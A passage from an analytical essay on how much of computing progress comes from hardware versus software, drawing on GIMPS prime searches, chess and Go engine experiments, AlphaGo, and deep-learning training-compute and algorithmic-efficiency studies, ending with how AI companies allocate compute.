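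GpuOwl seems to have made the influx possible but not to have caused it alone, since Durant didn't arrive until six years later. In those years, companies had filled datacenters with GPUs, largely for AI, and Durant wanted to show that the chips were useful for other work too. The $3,000 prize was too small to have been his motive.

Durant's machines probably account for much of the acceleration after October 2023. From then to autumn 2026, the estimated work per year averaged about three times that of the preceding three years. Newer processors and other volunteers must have contributed too, and GIMPS does not publish Durant's share alongside the milestones.

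The pool's computing power also varies a lot. The October 2021 home page lists 6,473 teraflops (trillions of operations per second). GIMPS's *PrimeNet Activity Summary* (2026) lists an average of 5,165 for the 30 days to January 3, with 1,213 active users. The home page in autumn 2026 lists 21,276. With so few active users, one person with a large budget can affect first-time testing more than a better algorithm does.

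### Why tests are a better measure than primes

According to the project's formula, a candidate with an exponent near 136 million has about a 1 in 1.1 million chance of being prime after trial factoring has found no factor. At those odds, each test must cost less than $2 for $2 million of spending to find one prime on average.

About 1.1 million candidates between Laroche's exponent and Durant's survive trial factoring. The same formula implies about 1.2 primes among them on average, so the chance of finding none was around 30%. Cook likewise calls the size of the new prime consistent with predictions. Volunteers found two Mersenne primes within two months in 2008, though the second was smaller than the first, and they set three records between January 2016 and December 2018. They set no more until 2024, although the range they had fully tested grew by 40 million exponents in the meantime.

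The size of a record also depends on which exponents people choose to test. When Durant found his prime, volunteers had tested every exponent only up to 122 million, so he was working well ahead of them. In June 2012 a volunteer completed the first apparently error-free test of a number with 100 million digits. The number was composite, but if it had been prime, the record would have become almost eight times as long without any change in the project's software or hardware.

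## Chess and Go programs: hardware and software measured separately

Anyone can run a chess program from the 1990s on a new computer, or a new program on a computer from the 1990s. This makes it easier to separate software gains from hardware gains in games than in factoring or computing pi, where most records were set with new software and new machines together. Even the best factoring comparison used a formula to estimate the old program's running time.

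Games also have an agreed measure of output. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 230 points gives 79% and 400 points gives 91%. Only the differences carry meaning, so a rating of 2,900 on one list may not match 2,900 on another.

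### What a faster machine is worth in chess

Grace found that the best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Her estimates of hardware's contribution are very noisy, but they are consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gain.

Chess programs look ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies, and a program must run about six times as fast to search one level deeper in the same time. In the 1970s Ken Thompson isolated the effect of depth by making versions of his program Belle play each other. An extra level added about 200 points at ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, or nearly 80 points per doubling of speed, and it added less above 2,000.

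Levy and Newborn noticed that the best programs of 1978 to 1989 also gained 200 points for each level that hardware added. Grace points out that software would then have contributed almost nothing, which she finds implausible. A comparison of two versions of Rybka, a leading program of the 2000s, supports her view, since the later version rated about 200 points higher on equivalent hardware.

Rating lists can be misleading when hardware and software change at once. On the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008. The association had just moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points. But a much stronger version of Rybka entered the list at the same time. Ratings also jumped on other lists, which had kept the same hardware, so the new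 computers can't explain the whole jump.

### Swapping the programs and the machines

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed two matches between an old program and a new one to separate software that is simply better from software that suits bigger computers. The first, on old hardware, would measure how little computing the new program needs to beat the old one. The second, on new hardware, would measure how much computing the old program needs to beat the new one. For example, the new program might win with 1% of the old hardware, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware.

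Each match gives a value for the software gain k at a different hardware scale. If the two values are equal, the new program is better by the same factor on any machine. If k is larger on new hardware, the gain is scale-dependent, and the difference reflects how far programmers have adapted their software to bigger machines. Christiano adds that the match on old hardware understates software progress if programmers stopped trying to improve play on small machines.

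Much of the experimental work came from a LessWrong user called hippke. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke ran 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and slower copies of itself and older programs. He then matched each speed to the year home computers reached it. Stockfish 8 played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, on a 100 MHz PC from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

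Overall, hippke estimated that the advantage of modern software equals a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power, or about ten years of hardware progress. The advantage was smaller on the slowest machines, where the hardware severely limits every program. He gave every version the same amount of memory, which may be more than the oldest computers had.

To make the comparison he had suggested, Christiano used curves that hippke measured for Stockfish 8 and for Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship. Modern software would have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing Fritz used. Modern hardware would have reduced the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware had contributed more than software at the 1995 level of play. At the 2015 level, software had contributed more, because Fritz can hardly reach that strength however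 much computing it gets. The share of progress due to software over those 20 years therefore depends on the level of play at which it is measured.

Testing an old program directly on new hardware proved difficult. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke ran Rebel 6, from a family of programs that won a world championship in 1992, against modern Stockfish overnight. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match showed that Rebel was worse but not by how much. Based on their published ratings, Rebel would on average draw one game in about 2,200.

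He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to match the newer one. Over those eight years, the speed of a good home processor rose about eightfold. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points when given eight times the computing. The gap between the versions was 379 points on an independent rating list, or 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which inflate differences because the program mostly plays itself. From these figures, hippke concluded that software explains 50 to 70% of the progress and hardware 30 to 50%.

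This split probably understates software's share. The independent list compares programs on equivalent hardware, so software accounts for all 379 points, and the 189 points from faster processors are additional. Software's share is then 379 out of 568, or about two thirds. Counting in doublings gives a similar answer, since a factor of 32 is five doublings and a factor of 8 is three. But hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, and Stockfish improved quickly by historical standards.

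Diminishing returns explain why k depends so much on the machine. In a comment on Christiano's post, hippke estimates that doubling the computing power adds about 300 points on very slow machines, about 70 at the speeds people normally use, and only 30 after about ten doublings. If a new program leads by 210 points at every speed, its k is 1.6 on a very slow machine, 8 at normal speeds and 128 on a very fast one.

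On a big machine, k is larger than a test on a small one would suggest, but the last doubling of hardware adds the fewest rating points. A better chess program therefore gives its owner little reason to take computers away from other work, unless winning by a small margin is worth a lot.

### Computing power in the historical data

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares ratings with computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and for Go programs since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 more in Go. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go ratings.

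The chess figure of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing is believable. Deep Blue's team had planned on 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, and hippke's 189 points for an eightfold increase is equivalent to about 210 for a tenfold one. The percentages of variation explained are easier to misread, because they measure how closely programs follow a line rather than how much of the progress came from hardware. In chess, computing grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which at 242 points per order of magnitude accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained annually. The same calculation for Go gives 74 of 84 points. By this measure, hardware's share was about 90% in both games, although the percentages of variation explained differ widely.

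Even 90% is probably too high, because software and hardware both improved steadily, and a comparison with computing power alone attributes to hardware any software progress made at the same time. Experiments like Hippke's avoid this by holding one of the two fixed.

The growth rates are more useful for studying reallocation. The computing power used in chess grew by 38% a year, doubling about every 2.2 years. People would get roughly that growth by replacing their computers from time to time, so there is no sign that better programs drew extra hardware into chess. In Go, computing power doubled every year.

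### AlphaGo

Go programs had long been weaker than chess programs because a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. Grace reports that Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. A handicap stone is a free move given to the weaker player at the start. Hardware accounted for around half of this improvement. Doubling the hardware added about 100 rating points, though later doublings added less, so a program won about 65% of games against a copy of itself with half the computing power.

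The Go programs of the early 2010s relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many quick games from a position and favours the moves that tend to win. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, added two kinds of neural network. A policy network suggests promising moves, and a value network estimates who will win without playing the game out. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015, and beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, four games to one in March 2016.

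Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, tested AlphaGo on one machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics processors. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs, a lead of about 1,080 points by the Elo formula. Some of those opponents were weak, so games against Crazy Stone, the strongest type of commercial program, are a useful check. AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones and won 77% of the games, which is a lead of about 210 points. Players traditionally give one stone per rank, and a rank is worth roughly 230 points on this scale, so AlphaGo's lead without the handicap was about 4 × 230 + 210 = 1,130 points.

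A distributed version with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors won 77% of its games against the single machine, which adds another 210 points. The table shows approximate leads calculated from these results, together with the weakest version DeepMind tested.

| Program | Processors | Graphics processors | Elo points above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | slightly under 48 | 0 | 0 |
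| AlphaGo, weakest hardware | 48 | 1 | at most 500 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 1,130 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 1,340 |

Software explains 84% of the jump if only the step from one machine to many counts as hardware. That share includes the effect of the single machine's eight graphics processors, whereas Crazy Stone used none. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, highlights the version with just one graphics processor, which rated about 2,200, only slightly above the best earlier programs. The largest version rated well over 3,000. With the new software held fixed, hardware therefore accounts for at least 800 of the 1,340 points. The figure is rough because DeepMind allowed two seconds a move when testing different hardware and five in the main tournament.

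The split between hardware and software changes again if we start with the hardware. Crazy Stone did not use graphics processors, so AlphaGo's cluster would have given it only about 25 times as many ordinary processors, which is less than five doublings. At 100 points per doubling, the extra processors would have added at most about 460 points, and software would have to account for the other 880.

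So software accounts for at most 500 points if it is counted first and at least 880 if it is counted second. Much of the jump needed both new hardware and new software, because the old programs gained nothing from graphics processors and the networks played only moderately well without them. AlphaGo's software gain depended strongly on scale, as some gains in language models do, so no single k describes it.

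Returns to hardware were already diminishing at the top of the range. Going from 8 graphics processors to 176, with a similar increase in ordinary processors, is about four and a half doublings. This added 210 points, or less than 50 per doubling, about half of what Grace found for earlier Go programs.

### Training and effort

AlphaGo needed hardware for training as well as for playing. Silver and colleagues trained the first policy network on 50 graphics processors for about three weeks, using 29 million positions from human games. The computer that ran the single-machine version of AlphaGo would have needed more than four months for the same training. The team then improved the network through 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, and generated positions from 30 million more games to train the value network.

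After this training, a single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the strong policy network, and used 15,000 times less computation. This software gain applies only to one step during play and excludes the computation used for training.

Christiano wanted to exclude such knowledge from his chess comparison if an owner of old hardware could not have afforded to produce it. KataGo, a later open-source Go program, illustrates the problem. A commenter on his post reports that KataGo reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core while examining almost no moves ahead, and that older programs can't reach this rank even on large clusters. KataGo benefits from a training run that was far too large for a single core.

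Brundage argued before the match with Lee Sedol that people should be somewhat less surprised by AlphaGo than they were. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on the project, while individuals, pairs or small university groups wrote most other Go programs. He found no earlier program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920, plus 280 graphics processors. He thought the new software had brought some gain on equal hardware, but much less than the headline comparison suggested.

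He also pointed out that progress had been closer to trend than it seemed. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was only about a year too early. In the months before AlphaGo's victory became public, programs from Facebook and others had also improved quickly by adding neural networks. At Grace's rate of one stone a year, AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone equaled about six years of normal progress.

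Brundage is right about the size of the software gain, but his argument doesn't show that hardware is a separate explanation. DeepMind had a reason to use hundreds of graphics processors only because its software played better with them. With a large enough budget, a software advance that looks modest on equal hardware can still produce a large jump in playing strength.

### Where the hardware went next

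DeepMind's next programs learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero (2017) reached a rating of 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best human players, according to *Truth From Zero* (2017). AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that the program's computing cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments.

Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. DeepMind used thousands of TPUs, chips that Google designs for neural networks, to generate its training games. In 100 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest, a lead of only about 100 points by the Elo formula. The new method and hardware therefore made much less difference in chess, where conventional programs were already very strong, than in Go.

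Other developers then found ways to train with far less computing. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, an open-source version of AlphaZero, trained for nine days on 2,000 graphics processors. KataGo's developer reported that it needed one-fiftieth of the computing similar programs used for training. At that rate, ELF OpenGo's 18,000 processor-days would fall to 360, or 18 days on 20 graphics processors. As with Bellard's program for pi, the saving let people without a large company's machines produce results that had previously required them.

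At least for a few years, DeepMind used more hardware each time its software improved, the opposite of what the pi enthusiasts did. It is hard to establish whether it took those machines from other work, because Silver and colleagues list the machines they used but don't report what the machines did before. They trained the first network with DistBelief, Google's system for spreading training over many computers, which suggests that they drew on shared capacity. It would also have made little sense to buy 176 graphics processors for a five-game match. The match with Fan Hui was therefore probably a small, brief case of reallocation.

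For the larger training runs that followed, the evidence points more towards rising budgets. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports a 300,000-fold increase in the computing used for the largest AI training runs, ending with AlphaGo Zero. The increase came mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. AI Impacts estimates that the cost of the largest runs rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, because hardware prices fell far more slowly than computing grew. A company can cover this cost by buying chips or by using chips it already owns. None of these accounts separates the two or names a Google project that had to give up machines for Go.

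## Deep learning since 2012: gains that grow with the hardware used

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network called AlexNet to label photographs. It won that year's ImageNet competition so clearly that much of the field switched to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580s, graphics processors (GPUs) sold for playing video games. Anyone could buy these chips, but researchers seldom used them for machine learning before 2012, according to OpenAI's history of training runs.

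AlexNet gave graphics processors a new use, roughly as GpuOwl later did in the search for Mersenne primes. It hardly counts as reallocation, since using two gaming cards for a week took almost no hardware away from other uses. But within four years, researchers were using hundreds of GPUs for a single project.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Researchers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as many, which works out to a doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012, the number had doubled only about every two years. At that rate, it would have grown about sixfold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

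Such increases came mostly from using more chips for longer, as Google's Neural Architecture Search of 2016 shows. It trained 12,800 networks to find a good design, using 800 GPUs for 28 days. That took about 5,400 times as much computing as AlexNet, with 400 times as many chips running for five times as long, and each chip 2.7 times as fast.

OpenAI's trend looks steep partly because it ends with AlphaGo Zero. The research group Epoch AI leaves out that program and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, because most of their computing went into playing games to generate training data. In a 2018 guest post for AI Impacts, Ryan Carey warned that growth at OpenAI's rate would soon become unaffordable. Growth did slow, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, compared with more than tenfold in OpenAI's count. Each year the chips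 became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long.

A faster chip can also cost more, so these figures don't separate cheaper computing from larger budgets. In a dataset of over 500 AI supercomputers, quoted by Human Progress, the leading machines' performance grew 2.5-fold and their hardware cost doubled each year between 2019 and 2025, so a dollar bought about 1.25 times as much computing each year. Multiplying 1.25 by 2 for spending and by 1.53 for longer runs gives 3.8, close to the observed 4.2. On a logarithmic scale, larger hardware budgets account for about half of the growth, longer runs for a third and cheaper computing for a sixth. This split is rough because it combines two datasets that cover different machines and slightly different years.

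Longer training runs can't keep contributing for many more years. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects the leading developers to reach that length around 2027.

None of these figures shows how much hardware developers took from other uses. The closest test is to compare growth in the largest runs with growth in total hardware. Excluding the effect of longer runs, the hardware in use at any moment for a leading run grew about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports, in a headline from November 2026, that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If capacity had grown at that rate since 2018, the leading runs would have used a roughly constant share of it at any given moment. This suggests that developers mostly bought more hardware rather than taking it from other uses, though one year's figure is weak evidence for an eight-year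 period.

Industry's share of the computing power in the supercomputer dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by universities and governments fell from 60% to 20%. Universities and governments very likely still gained computing power. They would have lost some only if the total had less than tripled in those six years, and the leading machines alone became more than 200 times as powerful.

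Some reallocation probably happened early on. OpenAI pointed out in 2018 that companies used most of their neural network hardware to run models rather than to train them, so they could repurpose large numbers of chips for training. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that developers could rely on small but quickly growing clusters until a training run needed about 10²² operations, and that they needed large dedicated clusters after that. If so, existing machines may have been enough for the first part of the growth in training compute, and developers had to build new ones for the rest.

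Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says that better software usually leads companies to spend more on training, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. This is the Jevons response in a case where the budget can grow. In the factoring records of the 1990s, by contrast, a software gain reduced the computing used, at least for a few years.

### Measuring a software gain by its loss

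A language model predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, which is usually a word or part of one. Its loss measures how badly it does this. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over a test text. A loss of 5.3 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 200, and a loss of 4.4 means about 1 in 80.

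Researchers find k by comparing how much computation an old and a new method need to reach the same loss. Effective compute is the physical computation multiplied by k since a reference date, which is how much computation the old method would have needed.

The same approach works for images, with accuracy in place of loss. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of the computing. In translation, the Transformer, a network design published by Google researchers in 2017, beat a method from three years earlier with 1/61 of the computing.

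The measured rate of software progress depends heavily on the target accuracy. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the computing needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, a little below AlexNet's level, and every 0.67 months for 88%, near the best results of the time.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results on two standard texts, from 2012 to 2023, rather than relying on a single target. They estimate that the computing needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, which compounds to a 22,000-fold software gain over the period. Physical computing grew by a factor of about 10 million. By these estimates, software contributed a little over a third of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

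The 95% interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, which implies a total gain of a factor of between 300 and 9 million. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the paper's first author, describes another weakness, which is that the model assumes every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption can bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, which Ho calls potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

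### Looking for the 22,000

If software improved 22,000-fold, researchers should be able to list and measure the improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried this with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a modern program with its older equivalent. They trained a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and measured how much more computing it needed to reach a loss of 5.3 with each older part.

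Every change tested gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. Moving normalization (the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range) from after each layer to before it gave a factor of 1.87. A better rule for adjusting the parameters gave 1.67, a better way to encode each word's position gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave 1.17. Changing the schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training made a difference of less than 5%.

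These gains also combine to less than their product. The complete modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that most language researchers used before 2017, but the separate gains multiply to 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a program are suited to one another, so an old part reduces efficiency more in a modern program than it did in programs of its own time. Multiplying published improvements will therefore tend to overestimate k.

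Estimates from the literature add a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), up to 3 for better training data, and 1.6 for better ways to split text into tokens. These multiply to just under 10 and bring the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the comparison at many sizes. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and fitted both sets of results to

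loss = 1.9 + A·C^(−α),

where C is the number of operations. The 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid, because text isn't fully predictable. They found an α of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as training grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the software gain as a function of scale:

k ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39,

where C is now the Transformer's computing. Each tenfold increase in hardware therefore multiplies k by about 2.4. At a loss of 5.3 the gain was 7.9, at 4.4 it was 29, and at the scale of 2017 the fitted curves put it at 77.

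The second change whose gain depends on scale was a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger network and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers put most of any increase into a larger network. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed, using a model called Chinchilla, that network and text should grow at the same rate. Following the 2020 recommendation wasted little computation in small runs, but the waste grew with the size of the run. The table gives the estimated gains at the 2023 scale of about 1.3 × 10²² operations.

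| Change | Software gain in 2023 | Does it grow with hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | yes |
| Chinchilla's rule | 3.7 | yes |
| Mixture-of-experts and the smaller changes | 2.6 | treated as constant |
| All together | 3,360 | |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 6.5 in Ho's 22,000 remains unexplained and may come from better data or many small improvements that nobody tested.

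The total of 3,360 is fragile. Gundlach and colleagues gave it as 6,930 in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, before revising it. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total falls to 485 or rises to almost 36,000. Ho points out that the estimate also extrapolates from LSTM runs about 100,000 times smaller than the models of 2023. Hardly anyone has spent years learning how to scale up LSTMs, as many people have with Transformers, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The finding that the gain grows with scale seems safer, since the gain rose from 7.9 to 29 within the range of the experiments.

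An earlier set of tests gives partial support. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, describes experiments by a University of Chicago team on a language model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale together gave a 3.5-fold gain. The team took its estimate of the Transformer's gain, 10- to 50-fold in large models, from the literature. The tests can confirm that the other three gains are small, but because they used only one model size, they can't show that the Transformer's gain grows with scale.

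The gain from mixture-of-experts may not be constant either. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later papers that both find an advantage growing with scale. Their estimates of its size differ widely, with 7-fold for 10²² operations in one and 20-fold for only 10²⁰ in the other.

### What this does to the model

If the software gain k is constant, moving a machine to the improved program adds only that machine's output, but if k grows with the amount of hardware used, the move also makes the machines already running the program more productive. Doubling the program's hardware then more than doubles its effective compute, because the reallocation also raises k.

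In this example, σ = 2, and the use from the first section that starts with 10% of the hardware has a software gain of 10 at its original size. The gain grows as h^β, where h is the use's new hardware divided by its old. The table shows the best division of the budget for three values of β, in this order: the value in the ordinary model, an arbitrary small power, and the exponent from the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs.

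| β | New hardware share | k at that share | Single-use output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 10 | 53 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 62% | 12 | 74 | 2.1 |
| 0.39 | 83% | 23 | 190 | 3.1 |

Without reallocation, total output is 1.48 in every row because h stays at 1 and the gain doesn't grow. The benefit of reallocation therefore increases with β, as does the amount of hardware worth moving. With perfect substitutes and β = 0.1, all the hardware moves and total output rises 12.6-fold, above the ceiling of 10 that the original k suggests. Nobody can measure k at the final scale until the hardware has been assembled.

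A cautious owner who tests a new method on a few machines will therefore underestimate it and might reject it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may be worse than the old ones on small machines but better on large ones. A trial on 1% of the hardware would count against such a method.

The table counts effective compute as output, which may overstate the gains from large runs. With the Transformer's exponent, ten times the computing removes only about 19% of the avoidable loss, so returns diminish much as they do in chess. Whether an owner gets increasing returns from training depends on how much a slightly lower loss is worth.

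Because software gains depend on scale, the split between hardware and software is also partly arbitrary, as it was for AlphaGo. At 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of software improvements gives perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give for hardware in the same time. At the scale of 2023, the same improvements give a 3,360-fold gain. Most of the increase from 20-fold to 3,360-fold would never have appeared if developers had stopped buying chips, so it could be credited to either hardware or software.

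Even the measured speed of progress depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, where the gain is fixed at 2. The programs are identical in both comparisons, and only the hardware has changed.

### How much of the gain is better data?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, objects to calling the gains that hardware doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". Millidge thinks most of them come from better training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and increasingly train on text generated by other models.

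Ho finds this partly persuasive. His best guess for software progress across all of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2- to 50-fold. At tenfold, the almost six years between the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would give a millionfold gain, though their designs don't look that different. Data could explain part of that gain. He also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with scale-dependent algorithms.

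Distillation, one kind of data improvement, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so part of the apparent software gain comes from the hardware used to train the larger model. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and used 3% as much computing in training. The 3% implies a software gain of more than 30-fold only because it excludes the computing used to train BERT. An owner who needs only one small model and has to train the large one first saves no computing.

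Better data probably explains less of the 22,000 than of other estimates. Ho and colleagues scored models on fixed texts, and cleaner training data improves a model's performance on practical tasks more than its predictions of an old test corpus. Data gains may also shrink with scale. According to a paper Forethought cites, filtering helps small training runs but hurts large ones, so with enough hardware it is best not to filter at all. In the illustration above, β would then be negative for filtering, and moving hardware to the improved program would lower the gain from filtering.

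### Byrnes's doubts about exponential trends

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that training has steadily become more efficient at close to the usual rates. He thinks that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and Chinchilla's rule, have brought less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, or about 30% a year. He accepts the explanation based on scale dependence. If developers had only enlarged the Transformer after 2018, Ho's method would still have shown progress.

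He also suspects double counting in Amodei's estimate that software improves about fourfold a year. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. It buys more, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold software gain, but each chip runs only as fast as it did before the purchase. Multiplying that gain by the growth in hardware therefore overstates the total increase by half. Gains of this kind are also limited, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its maximum speed.

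As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, a drop by a factor of about 600 in seven years. He suggests dividing this into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for data. He chose these numbers to be plausible and didn't measure them, so they show only that his account can fit the facts. He says he has no experience training language models.

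Commenters raised two objections. One commenter listed more than a dozen newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimated that one of them alone, an optimizer called Muon, gives about a twofold gain. A co-author replied that those techniques came after the period the paper covers. The second objection is that Ho's data include models of different dates trained with similar amounts of computing, so if the later ones were no better, his method should find no progress, whatever happened to the larger models. This is right in principle, but the commenter concedes that date and computing rise together so closely in the data that the results are very noisy.

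### Why hardware and algorithms keep pace

Grace found that algorithms improved at 50 to 100% of the rate of hardware. It is odd that the rates are so similar, because chips come from a few huge companies with large research budgets and tight coordination, while algorithms come mostly from small groups that watch and copy one another.

Hardware and algorithms may both improve quickly because they are digital, which makes formal reasoning unusually useful. Better software tools could also speed up both, since chip designers and algorithm designers depend on them. Or new algorithms could make each generation of chips possible, though chip makers don't usually describe their work that way. The remaining explanation is that faster hardware drives progress in algorithms. It lets researchers try more ideas, and it makes some known algorithms worthwhile that required too much computation for small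 machines.

Scale-dependent gains fit the last explanation best. If hardware determines how fast algorithms improve, parallel algorithms should also keep improving while sequential ones fall behind, since single processors have sped up much less than large groups of them. The Transformer's success over the LSTM is at least consistent with that, because a Transformer processes all the words of a training passage at once, while an LSTM must take them in order. Gundlach and colleagues count operations rather than hours, so their estimate of k leaves out this speed advantage.

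Forethought considers how fast efficiency would improve if hardware stopped growing, which matters for forecasts of AI research that hold hardware fixed. Using figures from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, it compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain along the actual path of hardware growth with a 155-fold gain for training runs held at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 in the second. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, so without another change of that size, progress on fixed hardware would be far slower still.

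But Forethought thinks the same findings could also be evidence for faster progress. If each scale of hardware makes a new set of algorithms worthwhile, then what researchers found at 10¹⁸ operations is a weak guide to what they would find at 10²⁷ or beyond. If hardware were frozen at a large scale, there might be many improvements left to find that nobody had previously had the hardware to notice.

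The closest thing to a real example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that export controls kept from buying the best chips. According to Josephson, the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours, about an eleventh of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and on less powerful chips. The techniques that helped most were ones that work best at scale. DeepSeek had less hardware than its American competitors, but the run still used more than 10,000 times as many GPU-hours as AlexNet.

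## AI companies: where compute went after reasoning training and cheaper inference

Most of the growth in AI training since 2012 came from buying more chips, which makes it hard to tell how much hardware developers also moved to training from other work. These sources are easier to separate over a few months, because an AI company can add little hardware in that time. Anthropic, for example, buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It runs this capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware's analysis of the company's 2026 IPO prospectus. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent years building software that places each job on the most suitable of its Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips.

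Even so, the budget isn't completely fixed. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That was about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts at nearly $10 billion for the quarter. Short-term compute costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts, so it made up less than half of the hardware. The higher price also gives managers a reason to reallocate the chips they already have before renting more.

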